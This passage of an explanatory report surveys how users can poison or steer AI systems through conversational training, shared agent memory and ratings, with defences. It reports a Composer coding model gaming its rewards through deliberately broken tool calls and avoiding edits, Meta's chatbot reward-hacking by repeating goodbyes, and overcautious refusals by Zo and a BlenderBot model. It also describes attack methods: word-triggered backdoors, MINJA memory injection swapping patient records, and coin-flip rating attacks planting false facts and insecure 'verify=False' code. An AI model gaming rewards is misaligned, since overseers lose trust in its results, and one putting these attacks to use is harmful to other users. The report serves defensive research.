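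The backdoor mostly failed with 1% of conversations poisoned. The chosen word then produced toxic replies 0.1% of the time in the BART chatbot and 7% in BlenderBot, even with repetitive insults. Each training run used 60,000 examples, and the hostile users sent insults in 40% of their turns, so the number of toxic examples was about

60,000 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 240.

Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents, 250, to plant a backdoor reliably in much larger models. But their models only had to learn to write gibberish after a fixed phrase. The chatbots had to connect a word in an earlier message with a variety of insults, which is harder to learn.

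### Filters and attackers who adapt

Weeks and colleagues tested three defences with 30% of conversations poisoned. The simplest filtered out toxic examples before training. A stricter version also generated 20 possible replies each time the chatbot spoke and discarded the toxic ones. The third kept the toxic examples but labelled them, then told the chatbot to write in the style of the clean ones.

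All three defences worked well against hostile users who did not disguise their abuse. The BART chatbot's rate of toxic replies to abusive messages fell from 61% to between 5% and 11%, depending on the defence and the filter. Its rate of toxic replies to the backdoor word fell from 90% to less than 1%.

The researchers then had the hostile users replace words with synonyms until a publicly available classifier no longer flagged the message, which did not require access to the defender's own classifier. This disguise made the abuse slightly less effective on an undefended BART chatbot, which gave toxic replies to 57% of abusive messages. The rate was still 37% with the simple filter and 18% with the stricter one. The disguised backdoor worked 13% to 47% of the time on the defended BART chatbot. On BlenderBot it worked less than 4% of the time, because only about a sixth of the disguised insults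 got past the defender's classifier.

How well a filter works also depends on whether its makers anticipated the kind of abuse users send. When Weeks and colleagues trained one only on insults, it caught 70% of the toxic messages sent to the BART chatbot and 60% of those sent to BlenderBot. A filter trained on several kinds of toxic language caught about 96% for each chatbot.

### Later tests on larger models

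These results are from 2023, and the chatbots were tiny by current standards. Some of the same researchers later tested a larger model, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained to behave safely. In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it on data that was 30% toxic. The model then gave toxic replies to 51% of toxic messages and to almost no polite ones. When trained on clean data instead, it gave toxic replies to 9% of toxic messages. Its safety training therefore did not prevent it from learning to answer abuse with abuse. The toxic examples came from existing collections instead of live conversations, so this experiment tested the training step without the rest of the cycle.

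Cheruvu and colleagues also had more success against disguised abuse. When their filter flagged an example, they replaced the toxic reply with a polite one instead of only deleting the example, and they trained the model to prefer the polite reply. When they repeated the 2023 attacks on the small BART chatbot, it gave toxic replies to 0.6% of toxic messages with this defence, compared with 18% with the stricter filter.

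Models can also be updated during a conversation. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) let four models with about 4 to 8 billion weights train on each message as it arrived. They found that this made the models more likely to obey harmful requests, by 13 percentage points on average, although the changes lasted one session and affected no other user. Neither of these later studies ran the full cycle of dialogue-based learning with real users, and their models were much smaller than today's leading chatbots.

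### Memory that users share

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. Many agents store each request together with the steps they took to answer it. When a new request arrives, the agent looks up the few most similar records and adds them to the model's input as examples. If all users' records are stored together, what one person writes can change the answer another person gets, even though the model's weights stay the same.

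Operators share records because it can make agents better at their work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on web tasks and found that their success rate on individual steps was 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points higher when they could draw on other users' experience than when they used only one person's history. Sharing personal preferences was less helpful. On a coding test, one model's score fell from 58 to 50 out of 100 when it could see other people's preferences as well as each person's own. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that companies increasingly use assistants with shared memory in workplace chat services such as Slack, and that similar systems are appearing in healthcare.

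People can spoil each other's answers in such a system without meaning to, through passive feedback stored in its memory. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database agent. One user asks it to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this explanation. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign of the error.

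In their experiments with GPT-4o, such leftovers changed between 57% and 71% of later answers. The researchers wrote the misleading conventions themselves and chose later tasks related to them, so the figures measure how easily a relevant convention spreads, not how often this happens in an ordinary office. Rewriting each record to remove personal conventions before storing it cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% in a hospital database. The hospital records included code the agent had written, and cleaning the surrounding text did not remove every convention.

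### Planting memories by asking questions

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that a user can plant false records in an agent's memory without any direct access to it. In one version of their attack, MINJA, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks about A and adds a false note that A's data are now stored under B. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, and the system stores the whole exchange. The attacker then asks more questions, shortening the note each time, until the stored question looks ordinary but the stored reasoning still contains the false step. When somebody else asks about A, the system retrieves these records, and the agent follows their example.

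The researchers tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of names or items the attacker wanted the agent to confuse, the attacker sent 10 or 15 questions, mixed with 30 or 50 ordinary ones from other users. On average, 98% of the attacker's questions left a false record, and 77% of later questions on the chosen subject got the answer the attacker wanted. Success ranged from 57% for swapping patients to 99% for swapping products in the GPT-4o shopping agent. The medical and shopping agents performed about as well as before on other subjects, but the question-answering agent's score fell by 10 percentage points.

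These results depend on all users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argued that this design was common, and that an attacker could still hijack someone's account if each user had a separate memory. Their attack was also easier than it would be in a busy system, because none of the ordinary questions concerned the chosen patient or product, so the attacker supplied every record on that subject.

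Even unrelated records sometimes interfered. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the success rate for swapping patients fell from 69% to 31%, probably because questions about different patients are so similar. The rate stayed above 80% with the shopping agent and a second medical database.

Correct records on the same subject made much more difference. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack with six correct records already in memory, two of them about the chosen patient. The success rate fell from 62% to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with a small Llama model. Raising the number of attacker's questions from two to four did not help the attack much. They tested only one pair of patients, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the result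 is consistent with rare subjects being easier to poison, since a new patient may have no correct records while one whom staff ask about every day will have many. *MemoryDojo* (2026) also found that filling memory with ordinary conversations weakened poisoning in every system it tested, though the attacks still worked.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

Some agents turn their successful tasks into general procedures, called skills, and reuse them. This gives a planted record another way to spread. *SkillPoison* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SkillJack, in which the attacker influences only the experiences an agent stores. The agent's software then turns those experiences into a separate skill, so the attacker never modifies the skill collection directly.

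*Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack in which every stored experience is harmless on its own, and the harm comes from combining them. An operator who checks the experiences one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

Models differ in how readily they rely on what is in memory. *AgentCanary* (2026) placed false records in agents' memories and found that most agents followed them, examining stored text less carefully than new material from outside. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant. Because the experimenters planted the records themselves, the study does not show how easily a user could create them.

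### Training and memory compared

Users' messages can change a chatbot's answers much faster through shared memory than through dialogue-based learning. A hostile message has no effect on a retrained chatbot until the operator releases the next version, whereas a stored record can affect the next similar question. A single exchange may be enough, as in *InjecMEM*, where Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one interaction to steer an agent's later answers on a chosen topic.

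Retraining can affect more people and more subjects than a stored record can, because everyone receives the new weights. In the toxicity experiments, the retrained chatbots gave toxic replies to test messages unrelated to the hostile users' conversations. A stored record affects only people who use the same memory and ask something similar enough to retrieve it. Within that range it can be very effective, as with the 15 questions in MINJA.

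An operator can read a stored record and, if the system logs its searches, find out which records it retrieved before a bad answer. False records are harder to recognise, because a statement such as "A's data are now stored under B" could be true. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag the attacker's questions. When told exactly what to look for, it caught 131 of 135 in one medical database but none of the 135 sent to the shopping agent. When told to look for risks in general, it caught 53 of the 135 sent to the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 innocent questions in the medical database.

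With dialogue-based learning, the operator's best chance to find abuse is in the logs, before training. After training, what the chatbot learned is spread across millions or billions of weights that can't be read like text, so the operator has to look for it by testing the chatbot. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to almost every message containing the chosen word, but testers who never typed that word would have seen a polite chatbot.

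Deleting a planted record can be enough to remove it if the agent has not already built on it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had repeatedly derived new skills from harmful ones. Deleting the original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. An operator can undo harmful training by restoring an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this also discards anything useful the model has learned since. To keep the useful part, the operator has to find the poisoned conversations and retrain the model without them.

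## Steering through ratings and behaviour

An operator can train a model on users' reactions to its output by turning each reaction, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted line of code or an annoyed reply, into a number. Hostile users seem to have less power here than when a chatbot learns to copy their messages, because they can only react to what the model has already written. But they also write the prompts, and a well-chosen prompt can often get the model to write what they want to reward.

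### From a reaction to a change in the weights

A training example made from a rating contains the user's message, the model's answer and the user's reaction. Preference tuning makes answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the poorly rated ones less likely. Some operators train directly on the ratings. Others first train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people will react to an answer. A reward model can score answers that no user has seen, so a fairly small number of ratings can affect a chatbot's answers to a very large number of questions.

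Meta built a system of this kind for its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) listed other signals operators could use, such as the tone of the user's next message or whether the user returns the next day. The researchers chose hearts because their meaning is clear and because new users who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

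Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, which is 100 times the natural rate, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then had a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights write four answers to each prompt and trained it towards the answer that scored best. Two other reward models, built from paid experts' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety.

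In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the original, or about 1,280 per million answers instead of 1,000 at Meta's usual rate. Its helpfulness scores fell by 16%. A version with less weight on hearts got 9.7% more, and its helpfulness scores fell by 4%. The answers became more cheerful, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions.

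It also said goodbye more often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8% in the version with the most weight on hearts. That version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still writing. Engineers call it reward hacking when training raises the score through behaviour that the operator never wanted.

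Meta's users were not trying to make the chatbot say goodbye, so this was passive feedback. But when ordinary people rarely rate anything, a group that rates everything has a large say. If ordinary users give hearts to one answer in 1,000, and a group that receives 0.1% of all answers gives a heart to every one, the group's share of all hearts is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 50%.

Han and colleagues called user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they did little to filter the heart data and relied on the safety score to limit harmful answers. That score was built to catch unsafe answers, so it might miss a polite falsehood about a small company. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

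### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on what programmers do with its models' output. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the training with a simplified set of rewards: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

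0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real rewards also depend on factors such as the suggestion's length.

The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Cursor used a version that gives correct results only for output from the model currently being trained, so it has to release each new model and collect reactions to it before the next training step. Releasing a model and collecting the reactions took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

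Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a commercial model that carries out whole programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor described the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own, CursorBench, and releases it to users if the scores have not dropped significantly. This online learning cycle takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day.

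Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less time for an answer. Cursor did not publish the underlying rates or the number of users.

The rewards also had two loopholes. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first threw away any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Composer therefore learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. Cursor closed the loophole by counting broken calls as failures. The second loophole was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Composer began asking more questions and making fewer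 edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argued that real users make loopholes easier to detect than simulated tasks do. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will complain. They added that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The argument depends on users wanting good code. Somebody who deliberately asks for insecure code, accepts it and leaves it in place would produce the same signals as a satisfied customer.

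Cursor's post does not discuss hostile users or report any case of someone steering Composer. The tests before each release would catch a general decline, but a bias affecting only one rarely used library might not change the scores. A five-hour cycle would also let outsiders see the results of an attempt the same day and try again, if their reactions had a visible effect. Cursor said it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Each user of such a version would supply a larger share of its training data, although a successful attack would reach fewer people.

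Some of Cursor's training does not depend on users' reactions. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5* (2026), the company trained that model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for Composer 2, and made some of them by removing features from real code.

### Why ratings look safer than text

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, gave three reasons why people have considered training on ratings low-risk. One person's ratings are mixed with those of many others. Preference tuning is supposed to change a model's tone and style more than its knowledge. And users can't write the answers they rate.

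Dilution gives little protection on subjects that few other people rate. Experiments are needed to find out whether preference tuning can change what a model treats as true. A small calculation is the easiest way to examine the limit on what users can write.

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt in one of two ways, and a user presses thumbs-up whenever the wanted answer appears. If that answer has probability *p*, the average push that one attempt gives to the weights is proportional to

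*p*(1 − *p*).

The factor *p* is there because the user can reward an answer only when it appears, and the factor 1 − *p* because training has little effect on an answer that the model already gives nearly every time. The push is about 0.001 at *p* = 0.001, 0.25 (250 times as large) at *p* = 0.5, and about 0.001 again at *p* = 0.999.

A model rarely produces an unusual falsehood unprompted, so a user who waits for one will wait a long time. If the user orders the model to repeat the falsehood, as people did with Tay's echo command, it does so almost every time, and a thumbs-up then teaches it little. The best prompt for this purpose produces the wanted answer about half the time.

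### The coin-flip attack

Hillel and colleagues, most of them at MIT, used such prompts. The results here come from the revised and retitled version of their paper. One prompt told the model to flip a coin and say that a wag is an animal from the African jungle that likes apples if it came up heads, or that a wag is not a recognised species if it came up tails. The attacker then rated the false answer up and the true one down. No such animal exists, so the researchers could be sure that the model had not learned about it elsewhere.

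The attacker has no access to the training data or the model's weights and never writes an answer. Given the attacker's prompts, Zephyr-7B, the small model used in most of the experiments, included the false statement in 68% of its replies. Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, did so in 47%, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, did so in 43% of 150 attempts. The researchers only tested the prompts on GPT-5 and did not train it.

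To simulate ordinary ratings, they used a public collection of rated answers called UltraFeedback. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. They trained Zephyr with KTO, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. KTO compares the model with a copy from before training by computing

*r* = log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability in the original model).

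A thumbs-up raises *r* and a thumbs-down lowers it. The effect shrinks as *r* moves further in the direction of the rating, so repeating the same rating changes *r* less each time.

After training, the researchers asked the model to choose between a true and a false statement about wags, without mentioning a coin. The original model chose the false one 5% of the time. The trained model chose it 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added a question such as "What is a wag?" to the end of each coin-flip prompt. The added question probably helped the model connect the rewarded answer with the question other people would ask. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed.

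A model picking at random between two options would choose the false statement 50% of the time. The coin-flip prompt alone therefore removed the model's ability to reject the invented animal, but did not make it favour the false statement. The 65% score indicates a real but moderate bias towards that statement.

The researchers also tried to plant false financial news, such as claims that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day or that Apple had cancelled the iPhone 17. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model chose the false headline 81% of the time. With 100 among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose it 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no hostile examples. As in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share.

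Hillel and colleagues suggested that this was because most of the ordinary ratings concerned other subjects. On a popular service, however, many people ask about the stock market, and some would rate accurate answers up. The experiment did not include a crowd of honest users rating answers to the same questions.

The 34% baseline also makes the result hard to interpret. The researchers attributed it to small models' tendency to make things up when asked vague financial questions, and argued that it made their test harder. But it could instead have made the test easier, because training can more readily strengthen an answer that the model already gives a third of the time.

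### Free answers and insecure code

The attack on facts almost disappeared when the researchers asked Zephyr open questions, as people usually do with a chatbot, instead of giving it two statements to choose from. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with the attacker supplying 10%, 30% or 40%, and each time Zephyr went back to the kind of answer it had given before training. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the planted material appeared in 16% of free answers, but an attacker who supplies half of all ratings no longer blends in with other users.

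Preference tuning can make a model state a false fact in its free answers. When the researchers put false answers to plain questions directly in the training set, which an ordinary user could not do, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of free answers. The coin-flip attack is weaker because it rewards the false answer only in reply to a strange prompt, so the model can learn that the answer is good there without learning to give it when someone asks what a wag is.

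Part of the gap may come from the training settings. For the free-answer tests, the researchers used update steps a fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, because larger steps had risked ruining the model's writing. The multiple-choice scores and the free answers therefore come from differently trained models, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the form of the question.

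To promote insecure code, the attacker rewarded Python programs that contained the setting "verify=False", which turns off the check that a program has connected to the genuine website. Someone who intercepts the connection can then read or change the data. With the standard 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model used the insecure setting in 60% of its free answers to coding requests and chose the insecure version 53% of the time in the multiple-choice test.

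The researchers think the code attack worked better because the model could already write such code. The attacker only had to make an existing behaviour more common, whereas planting the wag meant overriding the model's training, which indicated that no such animal exists. The calculation with *p* supports this explanation. A model asked for a quick script may sometimes turn the check off without being told to, but it will almost never describe the same invented animal by chance. If the explanation is right, ratings are most dangerous where a model already chooses sometimes a good and sometimes a bad way of doing something. Coding assistants make many such choices, although nobody has published a test of this attack on a commercial one.

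### Other training methods

The attack still worked when Hillel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, but the effect was much weaker. The model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 5% of free answers. Their wording leaves open whether the 11% is a total or a rise over the original model. They described the effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%.

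DPO can still be vulnerable to poisoned data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested poisoned preference data on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles images and text. With 8% of the training data poisoned, the attack still worked after five passes of DPO training on the same data. On two of the three tasks, it was already strong after the second pass.

Theory gives operators some reassurance. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed dataset may need many of them to mislead the model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) contrasts such attacks with those on bandit algorithms, where the attacker can alter numerical rewards. A preference indicates only which answer is better, so its effect on the trained model is less direct and harder to predict. The coin-flip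 experiments are consistent with this, since the same number of hostile ratings had very different effects on facts and on code.

A script simulated all the ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* when it built the dataset, so the attack was not tested against a real company's limits or filters. The main results come from one model with 7 billion weights and a handful of false claims, though the researchers repeated some of the tests on Qwen 2.5. They noted that commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders cannot examine, and said they had told the major providers about the attack. Their work shows that a user who can only write prompts and rate responses may change what a model later does for other people, but it does not show how many ratings this would take on a service like ChatGPT.

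### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

People have tried to steer at least one widely used commercial system through its feedback buttons. Google's Gmail learns from users who click "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explains that these clicks helped determine each sender's reputation, and that the filter immediately treated messages from senders with very low reputations as spam. Google also used the clicks to learn new rules for recognising abuse.

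Honest reports were scarce because many users seldom clicked the buttons, and many rarely checked their spam folders for legitimate messages. Somebody who clicked "Not Spam" in bulk would therefore face few opposing clicks on the same messages. Spammers could do this because they were already creating thousands of accounts automatically and getting people to solve the puzzles meant to prevent this.

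Bursztein (2018) reported in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is deliberate steering, since spammers have no reason to mark spam in their own accounts as legitimate once the filter lets it through to everyone.

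Bursztein did not say whether any of the four attempts changed the filter, how many accounts took part or how Google recognised them. The case is therefore good evidence that people will try to poison a system through ratings, but little evidence of how often they succeed. He also described 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to push it down the rankings in Google's and Apple's app stores. That campaign targeted a published ranking and not, as far as Bursztein reported, a model's training, but it shows that a crowd can organise mass ratings for little reward beyond amusement or spite.

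Spammers have advantages that people rating a chatbot usually lack. They earn money when their messages get through, and they can test whether messages get through by sending mail to their own accounts. Taylor and colleagues said spammers did this regularly. A chatbot user may wait weeks for the next version and then has to find a small change in answers that vary anyway. The user also can't tell whether the company included the ratings in its training data. Cursor's short cycle removes much of the wait, but not the other difficulties.

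### The search for a case involving a language model

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of outsiders deliberately steering a commercial language model through ratings or similar reactions. The flattery in GPT-4o came from passive feedback, and the loopholes in Composer's rewards arose without any reported attempt to exploit them. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because companies rarely publish their rating data and a successful campaign on a minor subject could look like an ordinary error in the model's answers.

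Discussions among people who oppose AI provide a little more evidence. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that described an action against AI. Many concerned tools that alter images to make them less useful for training, or programs that detect AI-written text. Only 151 posts, or 4.6%, were about data poisoning, which the paper defined narrowly. Most of those discussed Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to AI crawlers. None of the paper's categories covered manipulating a chatbot's ratings.

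However, their method would probably have missed many such campaigns. They first searched for the names of known tools and actions, which found nearly all the posts about image-altering tools but very few of the actions outside the named categories. Pressing thumbs-down requires no special tool, so this search could miss it. They did find calls for coordinated voting, but these targeted opponents on Reddit rather than a model.

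Some companies try to influence chatbots for profit by planting text online, which is more direct than rating answers. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that sellers of peptides had flooded a Reddit community about self-experimentation with posts intended to affect what ChatGPT and Google's AI search say. Companies that plant text can choose every word, and do not first have to get the model to produce the wanted answer and then hope that their ratings reach the next round of training.

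## How operators can limit what users change

Operators can limit users' influence by choosing which data to accept, capping how much each user's data counts in training, testing each new version before release, and undoing changes that go wrong. These defences can discard useful data, take time or cost money, and a patient group of users can get around any one of them.

### Blocking whole subjects

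The simplest way to keep hostile material out is to refuse to discuss the subjects that attract it. Microsoft took this approach with Tay's successor, Zo. Zo refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether friendly, hostile or neutral, but it would discuss Christianity. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, who described these refusals in Quartz in 2018, called Zo "politically correct to the worst possible extreme".

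A Muslim or Jewish user therefore could not mention their own scripture to Zo, even in passing. Microsoft's precautions also did not prevent every offensive remark. In July 2017, BuzzFeed News reported that Zo had called the Qur'an violent in a conversation about healthcare. A list applied only to users' messages would miss such a remark, because the bot raised the subject itself. Hostile users can also choose a subject that nobody thought to block.

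### BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta launched the first large public attempt after Tay to teach an English-language chatbot from open conversation. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion weights that any adult in the United States could talk to on a website after accepting its terms. The paper cites Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. A classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe. Users could rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and say why they disliked it. Meta planned to train later versions on the results in large batches instead of updating the model as people used it.

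In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed about 30% of participants as hostile. They counted a conversation as hostile if the classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they called relatively arbitrary. Paid reviewers rated 45.5% of people's messages in hostile conversations as good, compared with 75% in the others. People who came after press coverage were much more hostile than those who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch, and many of them wanted to talk about divisive politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

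People who abused the bot often still rated it honestly. Reviewers agreed with 81% of the thumbs-up ratings from hostile conversations, compared with 92% of those from other conversations. An operator that discards all data from abusive users will lose many good ratings.

### Judging messages and judging users

A filter can check each message separately or use everything a user has sent. Ju, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), on a test they called SafetyMix. Simulated users each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learned from the labels. In the main test, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

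To find the trolls, the researchers split the training data into several parts. They trained a classifier on all but one part, had it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. They treated a label as suspicious if it differed from the prediction. One method removed the messages with suspicious labels, another removed all data from users with too many suspicious labels, and a third combined the two.

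The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on clean test data. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In the last column, the trolls sent only subtly unsafe text, such as threats or insults without swear words, and always marked it as safe.

| Method | Honest users only | Half give mostly wrong labels | Half send subtly unsafe text marked safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
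| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method worked best against ordinary trolls because people who lie once tend to lie again, and ten labels are better evidence than one. Removing whole users worked less well by itself, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels. When everybody was honest, the filters raised the error rate from 4% to 5% or 6%. SafetyMix had only 200 training messages in each run, so the exact rates would probably differ in a large system.

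None of the methods Ju and colleagues tried helped against subtly unsafe text marked as safe, and most made the result worse. They suspected that the classifier had trouble because nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of such text. A coordinated group can create the same situation by choosing a subject on which few other people provide data to compare with its own. Its members can also keep their records clean by labelling other messages correctly for months and lying only about that subject.

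Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Reviewers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. Considering a user's other messages again helped to identify the bad ones. The operator must be able to tell which messages came from the same person, so the method conflicts with collecting data anonymously.

### Learning from the filtered conversations

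In 2023, Xu and colleagues used the BlenderBot 3 data to train an improved version, BlenderBot 3x. They first compared methods on a small model with 3 billion weights, using an automatic judge to estimate the share of good replies. Training the model to imitate everything users had written lowered that share from 83% to 79%. Training it instead on the bot's own past replies, sorted by the judge into good and bad examples, raised the share to 90%, and a second round raised it to 94.5%. These figures are probably inflated, because the researchers used the same judge to choose the examples and score the results. But in a sample of harmless conversations, paid reviewers also rated 94.4% of the full-sized model's replies as good, up from 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

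Paid reviewers helped more than the filter for hostile users did. A judge trained on about 94,000 ratings from the public was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users who disagreed too often with its predictions raised its accuracy to 82.0%. A judge trained on about 23,000 ratings from paid reviewers reached 88.8%. Reviewers give the operator a standard that outsiders can't easily change, but they cost money and may share blind spots.

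The researchers' small model also refused too much, as Zo had. They had trained it to answer unsafe messages with one stock sentence about changing the subject, and it used the sentence so often that the share of good replies fell to 40%. Varying the sentence and training the model not to use it in harmless conversations brought the share back to 90%, and more than 99% of its replies were safe even in the most hostile conversations.

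Meta continued this work in 2025, when Jin, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on requests that people had sent to ChatGPT (*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*). When a user's next message asked for an improvement, the model rewrote its answer, and training then favoured the rewrite over the original. This raised the model's scores on two sets of tests by 23.4 and 17.7 percentage points with a quality filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without one. The experiment used a fixed collection of conversations, so it does not show what would happen if users could react to each new version and try again.

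In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the day's successful shopping tasks. The users were simulated, and none was hostile. A separate model with fixed weights judged from each user's reaction whether an attempt had succeeded. One version of this judge counted polite remarks, such as thanks for a failed attempt, as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. With a stricter judge that accepted only clear verdicts, four of five models stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks. Their performance then declined because they had too few examples to learn from, and by day 60 they did no better than models that judged their own work.

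Keeping the judge separate prevents the model from learning to influence it. But Kongsilp's judge saw only the user's request and reaction, not the model's work, so a hostile user could get a bad result accepted by clearly praising it. Honest users caused a similar problem in a second set of tasks, where they couldn't see whether the model had succeeded. In those tasks, 80% of the examples the judge accepted were failures that users had thanked the model for.

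### Honest critics and minorities

Critics can object that such filters remove honest people who disagree with the majority as well as trolls. This objection applies to Meta's method, which discards a user's ratings if too many differ from what a model trained on other people's ratings predicts. Suppose everyone rates honestly, and the prediction differs from a typical user's rating 20% of the time and from a minority member's rating 35% of the time. If each person rates ten answers, and the operator removes anyone who disagrees with the prediction on six or more, it will remove about 0.6% of typical users and 9.5% of the minority. Members of the minority are therefore about 15 times as likely to be removed, and the remaining users will tend to be those who agree most with the majority.

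SafetyMix can't show how large this effect is in practice, because its honest users always give the correct label and so never disagree with each other. It does show that filters remove a lot of good data, since only 54% of the messages that the combined method removed in the main test came from trolls' bad data. Jin and colleagues counted feedback "misaligned with common expectations" as noise in their data, alongside harmful feedback. Yet in their sample of 5,000 ChatGPT users, 4.9% clearly preferred casual, humorous answers, and that preference isn't wrong just because 84.5% preferred serious ones.

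Leaving the data unfiltered could also harm minorities. Tay's trolls abused Jews, Black people and women, and a chatbot that learned from such messages would have treated those users worse. An operator can reduce the harm from filtering by having people read a sample of the discarded messages, especially criticism, and by checking whether some groups lose more data than others. It can also look for signs of manipulation that do not depend on the opinions expressed, such as one script operating hundreds of accounts.

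Personalisation avoids some of these disputes. Jin and colleagues gave the model a summary of each user's preferences, so it could learn that one person wanted jokes without telling jokes to everyone. This works for matters of taste, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's account of a court case is fair, because critics want the answer changed for other people too.

### Influence limits

An influence limit caps how far any one user's data can move the trained system. Operators can apply the same limit to critics and admirers without deciding which of them is right. Clipping extreme values is a simple form of influence limit, and in the one-number system it held the 5% group to about 0.05.

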